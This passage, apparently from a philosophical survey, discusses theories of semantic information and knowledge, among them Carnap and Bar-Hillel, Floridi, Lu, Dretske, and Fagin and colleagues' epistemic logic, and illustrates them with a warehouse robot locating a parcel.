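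Any self-contradictory sentence gets these scores, because a sentence's information must include the information in everything it implies, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence. Carnap and Bar-Hillel acknowledged that this might seem strange. They replied that information in their sense need not be true, and that a contradiction is "too informative to be true".

The reply is consistent, and it makes sense if information is only a matter of ruling things out, but it describes less well what an agent has learned. By this measure, a robot that stored both "the parcel is only in bay 3" and "the parcel is only in bay 5" would have infinitely many bits about the parcel, but it could not use them to work out where to drive.

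Several philosophers have tried to remove the paradox by distinguishing information from informativeness. Fresco and Michael (2016), in *Information and Veridicality*, argue that the result seems paradoxical only if we treat the two as the same, or treat logic as a theory of what people should infer. A sensible person who notices a contradiction looks for the mistake instead of inferring everything from it. Lundgren (2019), in *Does semantic information need to be truthful?*, holds that information need not be true, but that how informative it is depends on whether it is true.

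An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this dependence can't be simple. A caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "201 people will attend" is false, but it is more informative than the true statement that between 100 and 200 will. So informativeness seems to depend partly on how close a statement is to the truth. Distinguishing informativeness from information explains why a contradiction's high score need not worry us, but cont and inf then measure only how much a sentence rules out. We would need another theory of how much anyone learns from it.

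Gorsky (2018), in *The Dissolution of Bar-Hillel–Carnap Paradox by Semantic Information Theory*, instead uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Gorsky allows each basic sentence to be true, false or contradictory, so three basic sentences give 27 combinations instead of eight. A description that picks out one combination gets log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, even if it is contradictory. Contradictions therefore no longer get infinite information, but a contradictory description of the parcel's position now scores as high as a consistent one, even though the robot still can't use it.

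Floridi's better-known fix makes truth part of the definition of information. Coghill (2025) argues in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* that Floridi's formula still doesn't score contradictions at zero, and proposes one that does.

### The choice of language and prior

The scores also depend on which properties the language treats as basic. Carnap and Bar-Hillel treat every basic property and its negation alike, so a sentence that says an object has one basic property always has probability 1/2. If the robot's designer chose "in bay 3" as the only basic property, "the parcel is in bay 3" would carry 1 bit. With the three properties used above, it carries 3 bits, although the parcel and the warehouse are the same.

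Even with a fixed language, we have to choose a prior. If all 64 outcomes of the census are equally probable, "a and b are both male" has a cont of 0.75 and an inf of 2 bits. But with this prior, finding that a and b are male leaves the probability that c is male at 1/2, so we could never learn about new cases from experience. For scientific purposes, Carnap and Bar-Hillel therefore preferred priors that allow learning. One such prior divides the probability equally among the 20 possible statistical results, such as "two young men and one old woman", then divides each result's share equally among the ways of assigning it to a, b and c. The same sentence then has a cont of 0.7 and an inf of about 1.74 bits, and the probability that c is male, given that a and b are, rises to 2/3.

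Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought people could reasonably change their language as they learned more. They describe a New Yorker who calls temperatures above 75°F warm, those below 40°F cold and the rest temperate. In San Francisco, this person would call almost every day temperate, which would convey little, so it would be better to move the boundaries to 60°F and 50°F. This is sensible advice for someone designing a vocabulary, such as the parcel robot's designer, who has good reason to distinguish eight bays because the robot has to drive to one of them. But nobody chose a vocabulary for a trained network, and different ways of describing its states could give different scores.

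### Sentences without an owner

The sentence "the parcel is in bay 3" carries 3 bits even if the parcel is in bay 5. The theory therefore fails the truth test, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel did not intend their measure to depend on whether a sentence is true.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel also left out what any actual sender means or any actual receiver learns. They describe semantic information informally as what a sentence would convey to an "ideal" receiver, which has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics, along with every logical consequence of its other knowledge. A logical truth carries no information for this receiver. They compare it to an ideal gas, which does not exist but helps physicists understand real gases.

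The comparison is reasonable, but we can't use a theory of ideal receivers to determine what a particular machine has received. "The parcel is in bay 3" carries 3 bits whether it is stored in the robot's memory or written on a label in a locked drawer. The robot that has only a register contains no sentences, so we have to decide which sentence its state corresponds to before we can score it. We can then use the theory to calculate how much that sentence rules out, but not to determine whether the robot believes it or can use it.

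### Recent revivals

Engineers have returned to the theory through semantic communication, which aims to save bandwidth by transmitting a message's meaning rather than its exact symbols. In *Model-Theoretic Logic for Mathematical Theory of Semantic Information and Communication*, Saz, Xiong and colleagues (2024) extend Carnap and Bar-Hillel's language to relationships, such as "Alice likes apples", and update the probabilities as evidence arrives. They argue that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates, which eases one of the old limits if the evidence is representative. The choice of language remains a limit, and they acknowledge that their results depend on how an engineer chooses to represent the source.

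To compare sources described in different languages, they multiply cont by the number of possible states. But a sentence's score then increases when the language gains a property the sentence gives no information about. With eight equally probable states, "the parcel is in bay 3" scores 8 × 7/8 = 7. If we add a basic property for whether the parcel is fragile, there are 16 states and the same sentence scores 14.

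In a test on seven stories, the method needed 840 to 1,015 bits per story, compared with 8,462 to 13,862 for ordinary Shannon compression of the text. Part of the saving came from converting the English into logical statements. The receiver gets those statements but not the original wording, which Shannon compression preserves. The theory also leaves out the receiver's intentions and psychology.

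Later work in this line gives the observer's evidence a larger role. *Analysis of Semantic Communication for Logic-based Hypothesis Deduction* (2025) scores a possible state of the world as 1 minus its probability given what the observer has seen. When the 90% camera writes 3, the score for bay 3 falls from 7/8 to 0.1. The paper calls this score a reduction in uncertainty, but it seems closer to what the observer would still learn from being told that the parcel is in bay 3. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (2026) also assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world and updates them on evidence, and *Semantic Channel Theory* (2026) starts by fixing a logical language. Each theory can measure information only after someone has chosen the language.

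Lu (2025), in *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications*, makes a larger change. Lu objects that Carnap and Bar-Hillel give correct and incorrect hypotheses the same score, and argues, following Karl Popper, that information comes from testing a hypothesis against the facts. In Lu's theory, a statement y has a truth value T(y|x) between 0 and 1 for each possible state x, and T(y) is the average of these values, weighted by how often each state occurs. If x is the actual state, the information in the statement is:

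$$I(x;y) = \log_2 \frac{1}{T(y)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{T(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf, with T(y) as the probability, and the second is a penalty for inaccuracy. If "the parcel is in bay 3" is simply true or false, it carries 3 bits when the parcel is there and minus infinity when it isn't. Truth values can also be graded, as for a GPS pointer that is slightly off. The caterer's "201 people" would then incur only a small penalty for being off by one.

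Lu also shows how to estimate truth values from data. For the 90% camera, a reading of 3 has a truth value of 1 if the parcel is in bay 3 and 1/63 if it is in any other bay. The reading carries 2.85 bits when it is right and −3.13 bits when it is wrong. Isaac's list for a single reading has the same numbers, but Lu uses only the one for the bay where the parcel is. The average is again 2.25 bits, so Lu's theory gives Shannon's result on average while scoring wrong readings as negative.

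Lu's measure therefore no longer scores false sentences as highly as true ones, and it uses observed frequencies instead of a purely logical prior. A contradiction no longer gets infinite information, but its score is undefined because the formula subtracts one infinity from another. Someone still has to choose the statements and identify which of them a machine's state expresses. Lu concedes that the theory has not kept up with deep learning in representing the meaning of complex data.

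Luck is also still a problem, because Lu's result, like Isaac's, depends on which period the data come from. If the jammed camera reads 3 on a morning when the parcel happens to be in bay 3, that reading carries the full 3 bits when truth values are estimated from the period before the camera jammed, when it worked perfectly. It carries 0 bits when they are estimated from the jammed camera's readings.

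## Must information be true, and what turns true information into knowledge?

Carnap and Bar-Hillel gave "the parcel is in bay 3" the same score whether or not the parcel was there. The philosopher Luciano Floridi defines semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and true, so a false sentence is not information. Data are well formed if they follow the rules of some code, and meaningful if they have content in that code. When the 90% camera writes 3 and the parcel is in bay 5, the register holds well-formed, meaningful data but no information about where the parcel is.

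The veridicality thesis holds that information must be true. If it is right, an agent that is informed that the parcel is in bay 3 cannot be wrong about it, so knowledge could get its truth from the information it contains. Floridi would then need to explain only what knowledge adds to information.

### Arguments for the truth requirement

One argument that information must be true appeals to how we use words. A false policeman is not a policeman, and Floridi holds that false information is likewise not information but "pseudo-information". We can split "this is a false proposition" into "this is a proposition" and "this is false", but he thinks we cannot split "this is false information" in the same way. Dretske earlier made a similar comparison with decoy ducks. However, ordinary usage seems too mixed to settle the question. If a witness gives the police false information, we would normally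 say that the police received information and that it was false.

A second argument for requiring information to be true is that this rules out contradictions, which score highest on Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of information. The weaker requirement that information be consistent would also rule them out.

In 2007, Floridi tried to derive the thesis that information must be true from principles he considered standard. He assumed that amounts of information are never negative, that the amounts in two different pieces of information add up, and that a proposition certain to be true carries no information and so is not information. If an agent keeps adding information to a store, the total should therefore never fall. Yet Floridi thinks information is lost when someone changes a true statement in the store into a false one. He concludes that false statements cannot be information.

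*Reconsidering the Second Argument on the Veridicality Thesis, "Semantic Argument"* finds a gap in the last step. Suppose the robot's memory already records that the battery is full, and the robot adds either the true sentence "the parcel is in bay 3" or the false sentence "the parcel is in bay 5". Even if the false sentence carries less information than the true one, adding it does not lower the total amount of information in memory. Floridi's principles exclude false sentences only if adding one lowers that total. The false sentence would then have to carry a negative amount of information, which the first principle forbids.

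A companion paper with the same title treats negative information more seriously, suggesting that a false statement could reduce the information in others. The idea is not absurd, since Lu's theory gives wrong readings negative scores, but adopting it means giving up one of Floridi's premises. The principle about adding amounts is also too simple. "The parcel is in one of bays 1 to 4" and "the parcel is in one of bays 1 to 5" are different statements, but the second adds nothing to the first.

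### What false information seems to explain

James Fetzer objected that false theories can be scientifically productive. One of his examples, reported in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited* (de Medeiros, 2026), is the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Fresco and Michael argue that the thesis is false if information is to help explain how people think, because the mind processes true and false content in the same way. Similarly, the parcel robot's steering program responds to a 3 in the register the same way whether or not the parcel is in bay 3. An engineer explaining why the robot drove to bay 3 needs a word for what the register held in both cases.

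In *Information without Truth*, Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) distinguish natural information, such as what smoke carries about fire, from the conventional kind that words carry. They think neither kind has to be true, and that biology and cognitive science need to be able to describe an organism as misinformed.

The thesis also produces a paradox like the liar paradox. If the sentence "this sentence carries no information" carries none, it is true and seems to qualify as information. If it carries information, it is false and does not qualify. Lundgren raised this problem in 2015, and Thomas Ferguson developed it the same year into a dilemma between this paradox and the one about contradictions.

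Floridi replies to examples of useful falsehoods that they are useful because of the part that is true. If a man tells a mechanic, "My wife left the car lights on overnight, and now the battery is flat," when he left them on himself, the mechanic still learns that the battery is flat. De Medeiros objects that some useful falsehoods have no true part. Physicists learn a great deal from the model of an ideal gas, which is false of every actual gas, and they would normally say that it carries approximate information.

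De Medeiros also argues that the definition is circular, because data are well formed only relative to a code, and a code already has meaning. For example, the Voynich Manuscript is an undeciphered book whose symbols have some of the statistical patterns of a language, but nobody can say whether they are well formed without knowing the system behind them. A defender could reply that the symbols may follow a code that nobody has discovered. That reply protects the definition, but it doesn't help with a trained network, where most of the work is finding the code.

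Much of this dispute is about which word to use. We could call the register's 3 "content" every morning and "information" only on mornings when it is true, and both sides could then describe the same facts. Knowledge requires truth whether or not information does, and Floridi tells readers who reject the thesis that they can follow his theory of knowledge by considering only information that happens to be true.

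### Measuring distance from the truth

Floridi (2004), in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, also proposed a way to measure how informative a statement is. It starts from the situation the statement describes and measures how far the statement departs from it. This distance, Θ, is 0 for a statement that is true and completely precise. It rises towards +1 as true statements become vaguer, and falls towards −1 as false statements become less accurate. The informativeness of a statement σ is:

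$$\iota(\sigma) = 1 - \Theta(\sigma)^2$$

For a true but vague statement, Θ is the share of possible situations in which the statement holds. For a false statement that describes the situation completely, Θ is minus the share of its basic parts that are false. Floridi separately assigns 0 to the precise truth, +1 to a tautology and −1 to a contradiction.

To apply this to the robot, we can use the same three basic properties as before: being in bays 1 to 4, being in an odd-numbered bay, and being in bay 1, 2, 5 or 6. If the parcel is in bay 3, the scores are:

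| Statement | Θ | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel is in bay 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The parcel is in one of bays 1 to 4 | 4/8 | 0.75 |
| A tautology | 1 | 0 |
| A contradiction | −1 | 0 |
| The parcel is in bay 4 | −1/3 | 0.89 |
| The parcel is in bay 5 | −2/3 | 0.56 |
| The parcel is in bay 6 | −1 | 0 |

The first four scores are what Floridi wanted. But the false statement "the parcel is in bay 4" scores higher than the true statement that the parcel is in one of bays 1 to 4. Floridi accepts that a slightly inaccurate falsehood can be more useful than a very vague truth, though he would not call it information. De Medeiros objects that the formula does not separate true statements from false ones, so the veridicality thesis overrides its results.

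The square is also hard to justify. Floridi says that the first error in a statement should lower the score most and each later error less, but in his formula the first error lowers it by 0.11, the second by 0.33 and the third by 0.56.

Coghill argues that the measure does not even solve the problem of contradictions. In "the parcel is in one of bays 1 to 4, and it is not in one of bays 1 to 4", one of the two parts must be true, so the rule for counting errors gives Θ = −1/2 and an informativeness of 0.75. "The parcel is in bay 6" is consistent but gets all three properties wrong, so the same rule gives it the −1 that Floridi reserved for contradictions. Floridi removes the paradox by separately stipulating a distance for contradictions that gives them zero informativeness, but the counting rule does not explain why they are uninformative.

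Coghill's alternative puts vagueness and falsehood on two perpendicular axes instead of at opposite ends of one line. The informativeness of a statement, Φᵢ, is what remains after subtracting a measure of misinformation, Φₘ, and a measure of how far the statement leaves us uninformed, Φᵤ:

$$\Phi_i = 1 - (\Phi_m + \Phi_u)$$

Contradictions and tautologies both score zero, as intended, but every statement now scores the same as its denial. If the parcel is in bay 3, then "the parcel is in bay 3" and "the parcel is not in bay 3" both get the maximum score of 1. Coghill defends this result with a puzzle about two doors, one leading to a fortune and the other to death. One door's guard always lies, and the other's always tells the truth. If you know which guard is which, you can find the right door by following the truthful guard's advice or by doing the opposite of what the liar advises.

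This is true, but it depends on knowing who is lying, just as the shifted register is useful only to a program that corrects for the fault. If a robot believes the false statement "the parcel is not in bay 3", it will look everywhere except where the parcel is. Coghill's score therefore seems to measure what someone could learn from a statement if they already knew whether it was true.

### Closeness to the truth

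Martin Frické, Simon D'Alfonso and Gustavo Cevolani have developed rival measures that grade all statements, true or false, by how close they are to the truth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a caterer has exactly 200 guests coming. One simple method averages the errors of all the numbers a statement allows. "201 people will attend" is wrong by one, while the numbers allowed by "between 100 and 200" are wrong by 50 on average. The false statement therefore comes out much closer to the truth than the true one, which seems right for someone ordering food.

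Closeness is hard to define when there is no natural scale, such as a number of guests. In 1974, David Miller and Pavel Tichý showed problems with attempts to rank false theories by their closeness to the truth. Miller objected that the ranking can depend on the language. In the robot example, when the parcel is in bay 3, "bay 7" contains one error in the language used above and "bay 5" contains two. If we replace the third basic property with being in bay 1, 2, 7 or 8, the three properties still identify every bay, but "bay 5" now contains one error and "bay 7" contains two.

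De Medeiros suggests grading statements by how adequate they are for a particular purpose, which would at least give us a reason to choose one scale over another. If the parcel is in bay 3, a robot that can search the neighbouring bays would do better with "bay 4" than with "bay 7", but for a robot that gets only one attempt, both are equally bad. De Medeiros presents this as a research direction, not yet a theory. Such grading might help us measure how useful a robot's mistakes are, but an agent does not know that the parcel is in bay 4 if it is in bay 3, however small the mistake.

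### Being informed without knowing

Not all true information is knowledge. In *Semantic information and the network theory of account*, Floridi (2010) holds that someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right, as in Russell's example, is informed of the time but does not know it. A student who memorises a geometrical proof without understanding it is also informed of the proof without knowing it. For Floridi, luck can prevent knowledge but not information. On this view, the robot is informed of where the parcel is on the morning when the camera is jammed at 3 and the parcel happens to be in bay 3.

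Floridi uses a thought experiment to show what true information needs to become knowledge. An Oracle answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a magic coin, which always gives the right answer. A Scribe asks the questions and writes each one on a scroll with its answer. The method is perfectly reliable, and the Scribe has every reason to trust it. Floridi still thinks the Scribe has only information, not knowledge, because each answer depends on a separate toss and none of them helps to explain any other.

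He calls it uncontroversial that the Scribe does not know the answers, but reliabilists would disagree. The Scribe's beliefs come from a process that he knows cannot go wrong. Many people would say that he knows Berlin is in Germany and lacks only an understanding of why. The perfect camera is rather like the coin, since it gives the right bay every morning without any explanation. If the Scribe doesn't know, it is hard to see how the robot could know anything from its camera alone.

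### The network of questions and answers

According to Floridi, the Scribe lacks an account of each fact, which would answer the question "how come?" The answer can give a purpose, a history or a mechanism. If the water in a kettle is boiling, the answer might be that Mary would like some tea, that she filled the kettle and turned it on, or that a current is heating the element. For the parcel, the robot might answer that the noon van loads from bay 3, that a forklift put the parcel there at six, or that a stop on the shelf keeps it from sliding out.

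Floridi models an account as a flow network, which mathematicians also use to study water in pipes and traffic on roads. One-way links connect a source to a target through intermediate points. Each link has a capacity, which is the most it can carry, and a flow, which is what it does carry. Whatever enters an intermediate point must leave it. In Floridi's network, answers to yes-or-no questions flow towards the target, which is the statement that needs an account. The intermediate points can be witnesses, documents or databases, and for simplicity they pass on answers without adding, losing or repeating any.

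Suppose "the parcel is in bay 3" raises six such questions, and the robot can get up to four of the answers from a delivery log and up to three from a dispatch schedule. Together, the two sources can supply all six. If the log goes offline, the robot can get at most three answers, and the statement has no adequate account. A standard theorem shows that the greatest possible flow through a network equals the capacity of its narrowest bottleneck. Floridi uses it to identify sources that an account does not need, and to define perfect testimony as a chain of witnesses that never reduces the flow.

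The theorem covers how many answers there are, but not whether they are correct or relevant. Floridi acknowledges that the theory does not specify which questions to ask or how to answer them. He compares himself to an engineer who designs a communication system without deciding what people will say over it. The comparison makes sense for the network, but an account of knowledge needs more, because six correct answers to irrelevant questions would not help the robot.

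Under Floridi's definition, an agent knows a statement t if and only if t is semantic information, a network A correctly accounts for t, the agent is informed that t, and the agent is informed that A accounts for t. Floridi also allows degrees of knowledge. Mary may know that her television is broken, but a repairer who can answer more questions about the fault knows it better.

This works well for expertise but less well for ordinary perception. Floridi accepts that some information, such as certain facts about prehistoric civilisations, can never become knowledge because nobody can find the source that would account for it. But someone who sees an ancient carved stone in a field surely knows that it is there, even if nobody ever finds out how it got there. Similarly, a robot with a working camera might know where the parcel is without knowing anything about forklifts.

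### Does the network keep out luck?

Floridi thinks that his definition escapes Gettier cases and that no repair of the traditional analysis could. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth as Correctness for Semantic Information* (2009), he cites an earlier proof that Gettier problems are a special case of the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals will win only if they attack together but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a time for the attack but cannot be sure that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but cannot be sure that it arrived either. No number of further confirmations makes both certain that they will attack together.

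Floridi compares the truth of a proposition and the agent's justification for it to the generals in the two generals problem. Because truth and justification are independent, they can always fail to connect in the right way without the agent noticing. He likens efforts to repair the traditional analysis of knowledge to trying to square the circle with a ruler and compass.

The comparison supports only the conclusion that a justified belief can be true by luck if justification is fallible and nothing else connects it to the truth, as in Zagzebski's recipe for Gettier cases. Goldman's and Sosa's definitions of knowledge add such a connection, and the problem of the two generals does not show that definitions like these must fail. The two cases also differ because the generals need messages to coordinate, while a belief can be true without any exchange of messages.

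Floridi's own solution is to link truth and justification from the start, so that they don't have to be coordinated later. An explanation of why metals expand when heated is correct only if it applies to the metals that expand. A correct account therefore always fits the fact it accounts for, and Floridi concludes that Gettier cases cannot arise.

Under the theory, the simplest robot does not know that the parcel is in bay 3, whether its camera is jammed or working. It has only its register and steering, so it has no account of why the parcel is there. This result seems right for the jammed camera, but the theory misses the difference between the two cases that the luck test is about, because Floridi's questions are about why the parcel is in bay 3 and the jam affects why the register holds a 3.

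Giving the robot an account of how the parcel got there does not solve this. Suppose forklifts deliver every parcel, and a programmer adds the sentence "a forklift put it there" to every location the camera reports. When a jammed camera happens to give the right location, the added sentence is true too. Floridi could reply that the account must also include the delivery time and the reason for choosing that bay.

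Suppose the robot also reads a delivery log that froze yesterday. Its last, undated entry records that a forklift put the parcel in bay 3 at six because the noon van loads there. Today, a forklift put another parcel in bay 3 at six for the same reason. The robot takes the entry to be about today's parcel, and the jammed camera's output matches it. The robot now has a true statement about where the parcel is and a correct account of why it is there. If someone looking at a stopped clock can be informed of the time, this robot is informed of both the location and the reason. It meets all four of Floridi's conditions, but it is right only by luck.

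Floridi considers the objection that his theory merely moves the gap to the relation between a correct account and the agent who holds it. He replies that the remaining problem is the sceptical one of how an agent can be certain that its account is correct. Every theory of knowledge faces that problem, so he thinks it is progress to have only that one left.

But we can grant that agents need not be certain of their accounts and still deny that this robot knows where the parcel is, so the frozen log is not a sceptical problem. Floridi could require the agent to *know* that its account is correct, but the definition would then be circular, and that further knowledge would need its own account. He could instead require the agent to have got the account in the right way, but that would bring back the questions about causes and reliability that he wanted to avoid.

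### Dogs, textbooks and robots

Floridi allows that a textbook or Wikipedia contains knowledge, in the sense that it contains information along with accounts of it. But he thinks knowing something requires understanding it, and he concluded in 2010 that the artificial agents of the time could hold knowledge but did not know anything. He did not rule out that future agents might. Researchers were already building expert systems that could explain their operations to users, but Floridi did not count those explanations as accounts of the relevant kind.

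Floridi says that a dog can know that the neighbour's cat is a nasty beast, even though the dog cannot explain why, because we can attribute to it an implicit memory of the events that led it to that view. He also sees no problem in attributing a reasonable level of understanding to animals, though not to machines.

If an implicit memory is enough of an account for the dog, a working delivery log should be enough for the robot. The difference must then lie in understanding, which the flow network does not define. A robot could get all six answers about the parcel from a table that its designer wrote, and the network would be the same as if the robot had worked them out itself. A language model can now answer questions about the purposes, histories and mechanisms of many things, so a lack of answers is no longer a good reason to deny that machines know anything. To apply Floridi's theory to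 a language model, we would need a test of whether it understands its answers, and he does not provide one.

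## Does an agent know whatever its internal state guarantees?

The robot with the frozen delivery log was right by luck, because its internal state would have been the same wherever the parcel was. We could exclude such cases by requiring a guarantee. An agent would then know that the parcel is in bay 3 only if the parcel had to be there for the agent to be in its present state. In the 1980s, Fred Dretske used this idea to define the information in a single signal, and computer scientists used it to define what a machine knows.

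### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised a theory that he had published as a book two years earlier. He thought Shannon's averages were the wrong quantities for a theory of content. We can average how much information two messages carry, but nothing is the average of the news that someone's grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. Dretske kept Shannon's conditional probabilities, though, and used them to define the content of one signal. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if:

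$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A report that bay 1 is empty carries the information that the parcel is in bay 3 if the robot already knows that the other six bays are empty, but not otherwise. Defining information in terms of k may look circular, since Dretske later defines knowledge in terms of information. He replies that we can apply the definition again to each item in k, until no unexplained knowledge is left.

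When the perfect camera writes 3 to the register, the probability that the parcel is in bay 3 rises from 1/8 to 1, so the register carries the information that the parcel is there. It could not carry that information if the parcel were anywhere else.

Dretske also requires the probability to come from a law, so a coincidental correlation carries no information, however long it lasts. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of the room it is in, but not about a distant room that happens to be equally warm. Similarly, if every parcel in bay 3 this year has happened to be red, a 3 in the register still carries no information about colour.

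The law requirement partly helps with the content test, because it separates facts that go together only by accident, though not facts that a law or a definition ties together. Dretske accepts that a signal usually carries many pieces of information. The sound of a doorbell, for example, carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button. Similarly, the robot's 3 carries the information that the parcel is in bay 3, that it is in an odd-numbered bay and that it is not in bay 5.

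### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske requires certainty partly because he finds the consequences of a lower threshold for conjunctions unacceptable. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that s is both.

Another reason is that information should survive copying. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. Dretske calls this the xerox principle. Suppose the 90% camera sends its number to the planning software over a link with the same error rate and the same kinds of errors. With a threshold of 0.85, the planner's 3 carries the information that the register holds 3, and the register's 3 carries the information that the parcel is in bay 3. But given the planner's 3, the probability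 that the parcel is in bay 3 is only about 81%, so the planner's 3 does not carry that information, even though each step met the threshold.

Dretske's remaining reason is that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, the probability that it is red is 0.94. We clearly can't know from this that the ball is red, and Dretske asks why we should think we have the information that it is.

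The example is persuasive, but the bag is more like the supplier's records than like a camera. The proportions in the bag would be the same whichever ball came out, while a camera responds to the particular parcel in front of it. So the bag shows that a probability of 0.94 is not always enough for knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether 0.94 from a good sensor might be enough. The arguments about conjunctions and copying apply wherever the probability comes from.

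### Belief that information causes

Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused or sustained by information. He limits the definition to perception and to facts that could have been otherwise. Information causes a belief only if the feature of the signal that carries the information also produces the belief. Suppose a friend has promised to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, and someone else might have been at the door, you don't know it, even though you heard the right pattern.

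Dretske wanted a definition on which frogs, rats and dogs could know things. On his account, animals don't need reasons to know something, just as people don't need reasons to know that there is wine left in a bottle in front of them in good light. A knower also doesn't have to be reliable in general. A gullible man who believes everything he hears can still know that there are three elephants in the backyard when he sees them.

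Most of the information in a signal never becomes belief. When you glance around a well-lit room, your visual experience may contain the information that 28 people are there, but if you haven't counted them, you don't believe that there are 28. Dretske thinks recognition begins only when a system discards most of the information it receives and keeps one piece, such as the fact that something is an apple, without its size, colour or position. By this standard, a machine that passes on its whole camera image recognises nothing. The parcel robot's register meets Dretske's condition because it keeps the bay number and discards the rest of the image.

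His account handles luck well. When the camera has jammed at 3, the reading leaves the probability that the parcel is in bay 3 at 1/8, so the robot has no information about the parcel's location and cannot know that it is in bay 3, even if it is. The account also avoids Zagzebski's recipe for Gettier cases, since a belief that comes from the information that it is true cannot be false. It also implies that nobody knows before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose, since the ticket still has some chance of winning.

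Dretske hoped in this way to do without justification. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) argues that he failed, and that nobody can tighten the theory enough without bringing justification back. Suppose the robot has a working camera and a maintenance log that wrongly reports that the camera has failed. If the robot ignores the log, information about the parcel still causes its belief, so on Dretske's definition it knows where the parcel is. Many people would hesitate to say that a person who ignored such a warning had knowledge. Dretske could accept the result, since he never required knowers to have good reasons, but the example shows that his definition leaves out any reasons the robot has to distrust its camera.

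### What a machine's state rules out

The logical version of the idea needs neither beliefs nor causes. It builds on Rosenschein's alternative to the stored-sentence view, which he called the situated-automata approach and which treats knowledge as a relation between the machine's state and its environment. Fagin and colleagues gave the relation a precise form. In their model, a global state specifies the state of the environment and the local state of each component of the system. A run is one complete way the system could develop over time, and they identify a system with the set of its possible runs. A component *i* knows φ in a global state *s* if and only if φ is true in every global state of the system where *i* has the same local state:

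$$s \models K_i\varphi \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s' \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } s' \text{ with } s'_i = s_i$$

With the perfect camera, the parcel is in bay 3 in every global state where the register holds 3, so the robot knows that the parcel is there. The set of possible runs determines what the register's value guarantees, much as laws do in Dretske's account.

This kind of knowledge obeys the axioms of a logic called S5. Whatever an agent knows is true. If it knows *p* and knows that *p* implies *q*, it also knows *q*. If it knows something, it knows that it knows it, and if it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. S5 also includes the ordinary laws of "and", "or" and "not", and a rule that agents know everything provable in the logic.

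The axioms hold because we can sort the global states into groups by what the register contains, and the robot knows exactly what is true throughout the group containing the actual state. Anything true throughout that group is true in the actual state, so whatever the robot knows is true. The robot also knows the same things in every state of the group, so "The robot knows that *p*" is either true throughout the group or false throughout it. The robot therefore knows whether it knows that *p*.

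These axioms look far too strong for human knowledge, since people overlook what follows from their beliefs and are often unaware of their own ignorance. They also lead to logical omniscience, which no machine with limited computing time could achieve in the ordinary sense. Fagin and colleagues reply that the axioms are uncontroversial for their "external" notion of knowledge, which is for the designer and which the machine cannot use to answer questions. They treat time similarly, in that the designer can say what happens at step 12 even if no component has a clock. In this sense, the robot that has only a register and steering knows that it knows where the parcel is, even though it has no state that represents its own knowledge.

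Rosenschein and Kaelbling also applied the definition to the parts of a machine, treating each as a separate agent. They started with individual logic gates and delays, and traced the information each one received from the others. In the parcel robot, the camera, the register and the steering program would each know something different. A 1994 overview, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling – situated automata*, describes a program called RULER that builds such machines. The programmer might tell RULER that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it rains, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. RULER produces a circuit that does this without storing any sentences about rain. RULER does the reasoning before the machine runs, and designers can prove how long the circuit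 will take to respond.

### What Alice can know about Bob

The axioms alone do not determine which states of knowledge a machine can reach. Fagin and colleagues show this with two robots, Alice and Bob, and a fact *p* about the environment, such as that it is raining in San Francisco. Alice doesn't know whether *p* is true, but she knows that if *p* is true, Bob knows it, and if *p* is false, Bob doesn't know that. This is consistent with S5, but Fagin and Vardi had earlier proved that it can never arise between robots that observe their environment, exchange honest messages and never forget anything.

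Suppose *p* is false. Then neither robot knows that it is false. Bob could truthfully tell Alice, "I don't know *p*." She would then rule out the case where *p* is true and Bob knows it, and conclude that *p* is false. But two robots cannot discover that it isn't raining just by talking if neither knew anything about the weather beforehand. So *p* must be true. The same argument works in every situation where Alice has the same information, so she knows *p*, contrary to what we assumed.

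Fagin and colleagues found three ways for Alice to get into the state the proof claims to rule out. In one, *p* is "the line between us is working". Alice sends "Hello", and Bob receives it, so he knows *p*. Alice can't tell whether the message arrived, but she knows that either the line works and Bob knows it, or the line is down and Bob can't tell, because he doesn't know whether she sent anything. The proof fails here because, if the line were down, Bob could not tell Alice that he doesn't know whether it works.

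The proof still fails even if Bob has a separate, reliable line back to Alice and can report that "Hello" arrived. The arrival revealed a fact about the environment that neither robot knew before, so communication did more than pool what they had already observed.

The third way depends on forgetting. Suppose Alice knows that Bob never forgets that *p* is true once he knows it, but may forget that *p* is false. Bob tells her that he knows whether *p* is true, and later that he doesn't know that *p* is false. Alice can conclude that either *p* is true and Bob knows it, or *p* is false and he has forgotten.

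The original proof therefore needs three assumptions: the robots never forget, their first states come from independent observations of the environment, and the environment does not affect what happens to them afterwards. If all three hold, S5 is incomplete, and Fagin and colleagues add the axiom that if the robots could rule out a complete state of the environment by pooling their knowledge, at least one of them can already rule it out alone. For example, if one sensor detects whether the parcel is in bays 1 to 4 and another detects whether its bay number is odd, at least one of the sensors alone excludes each bay that they exclude together. If any of the three assumptions fails, S5 is complete.

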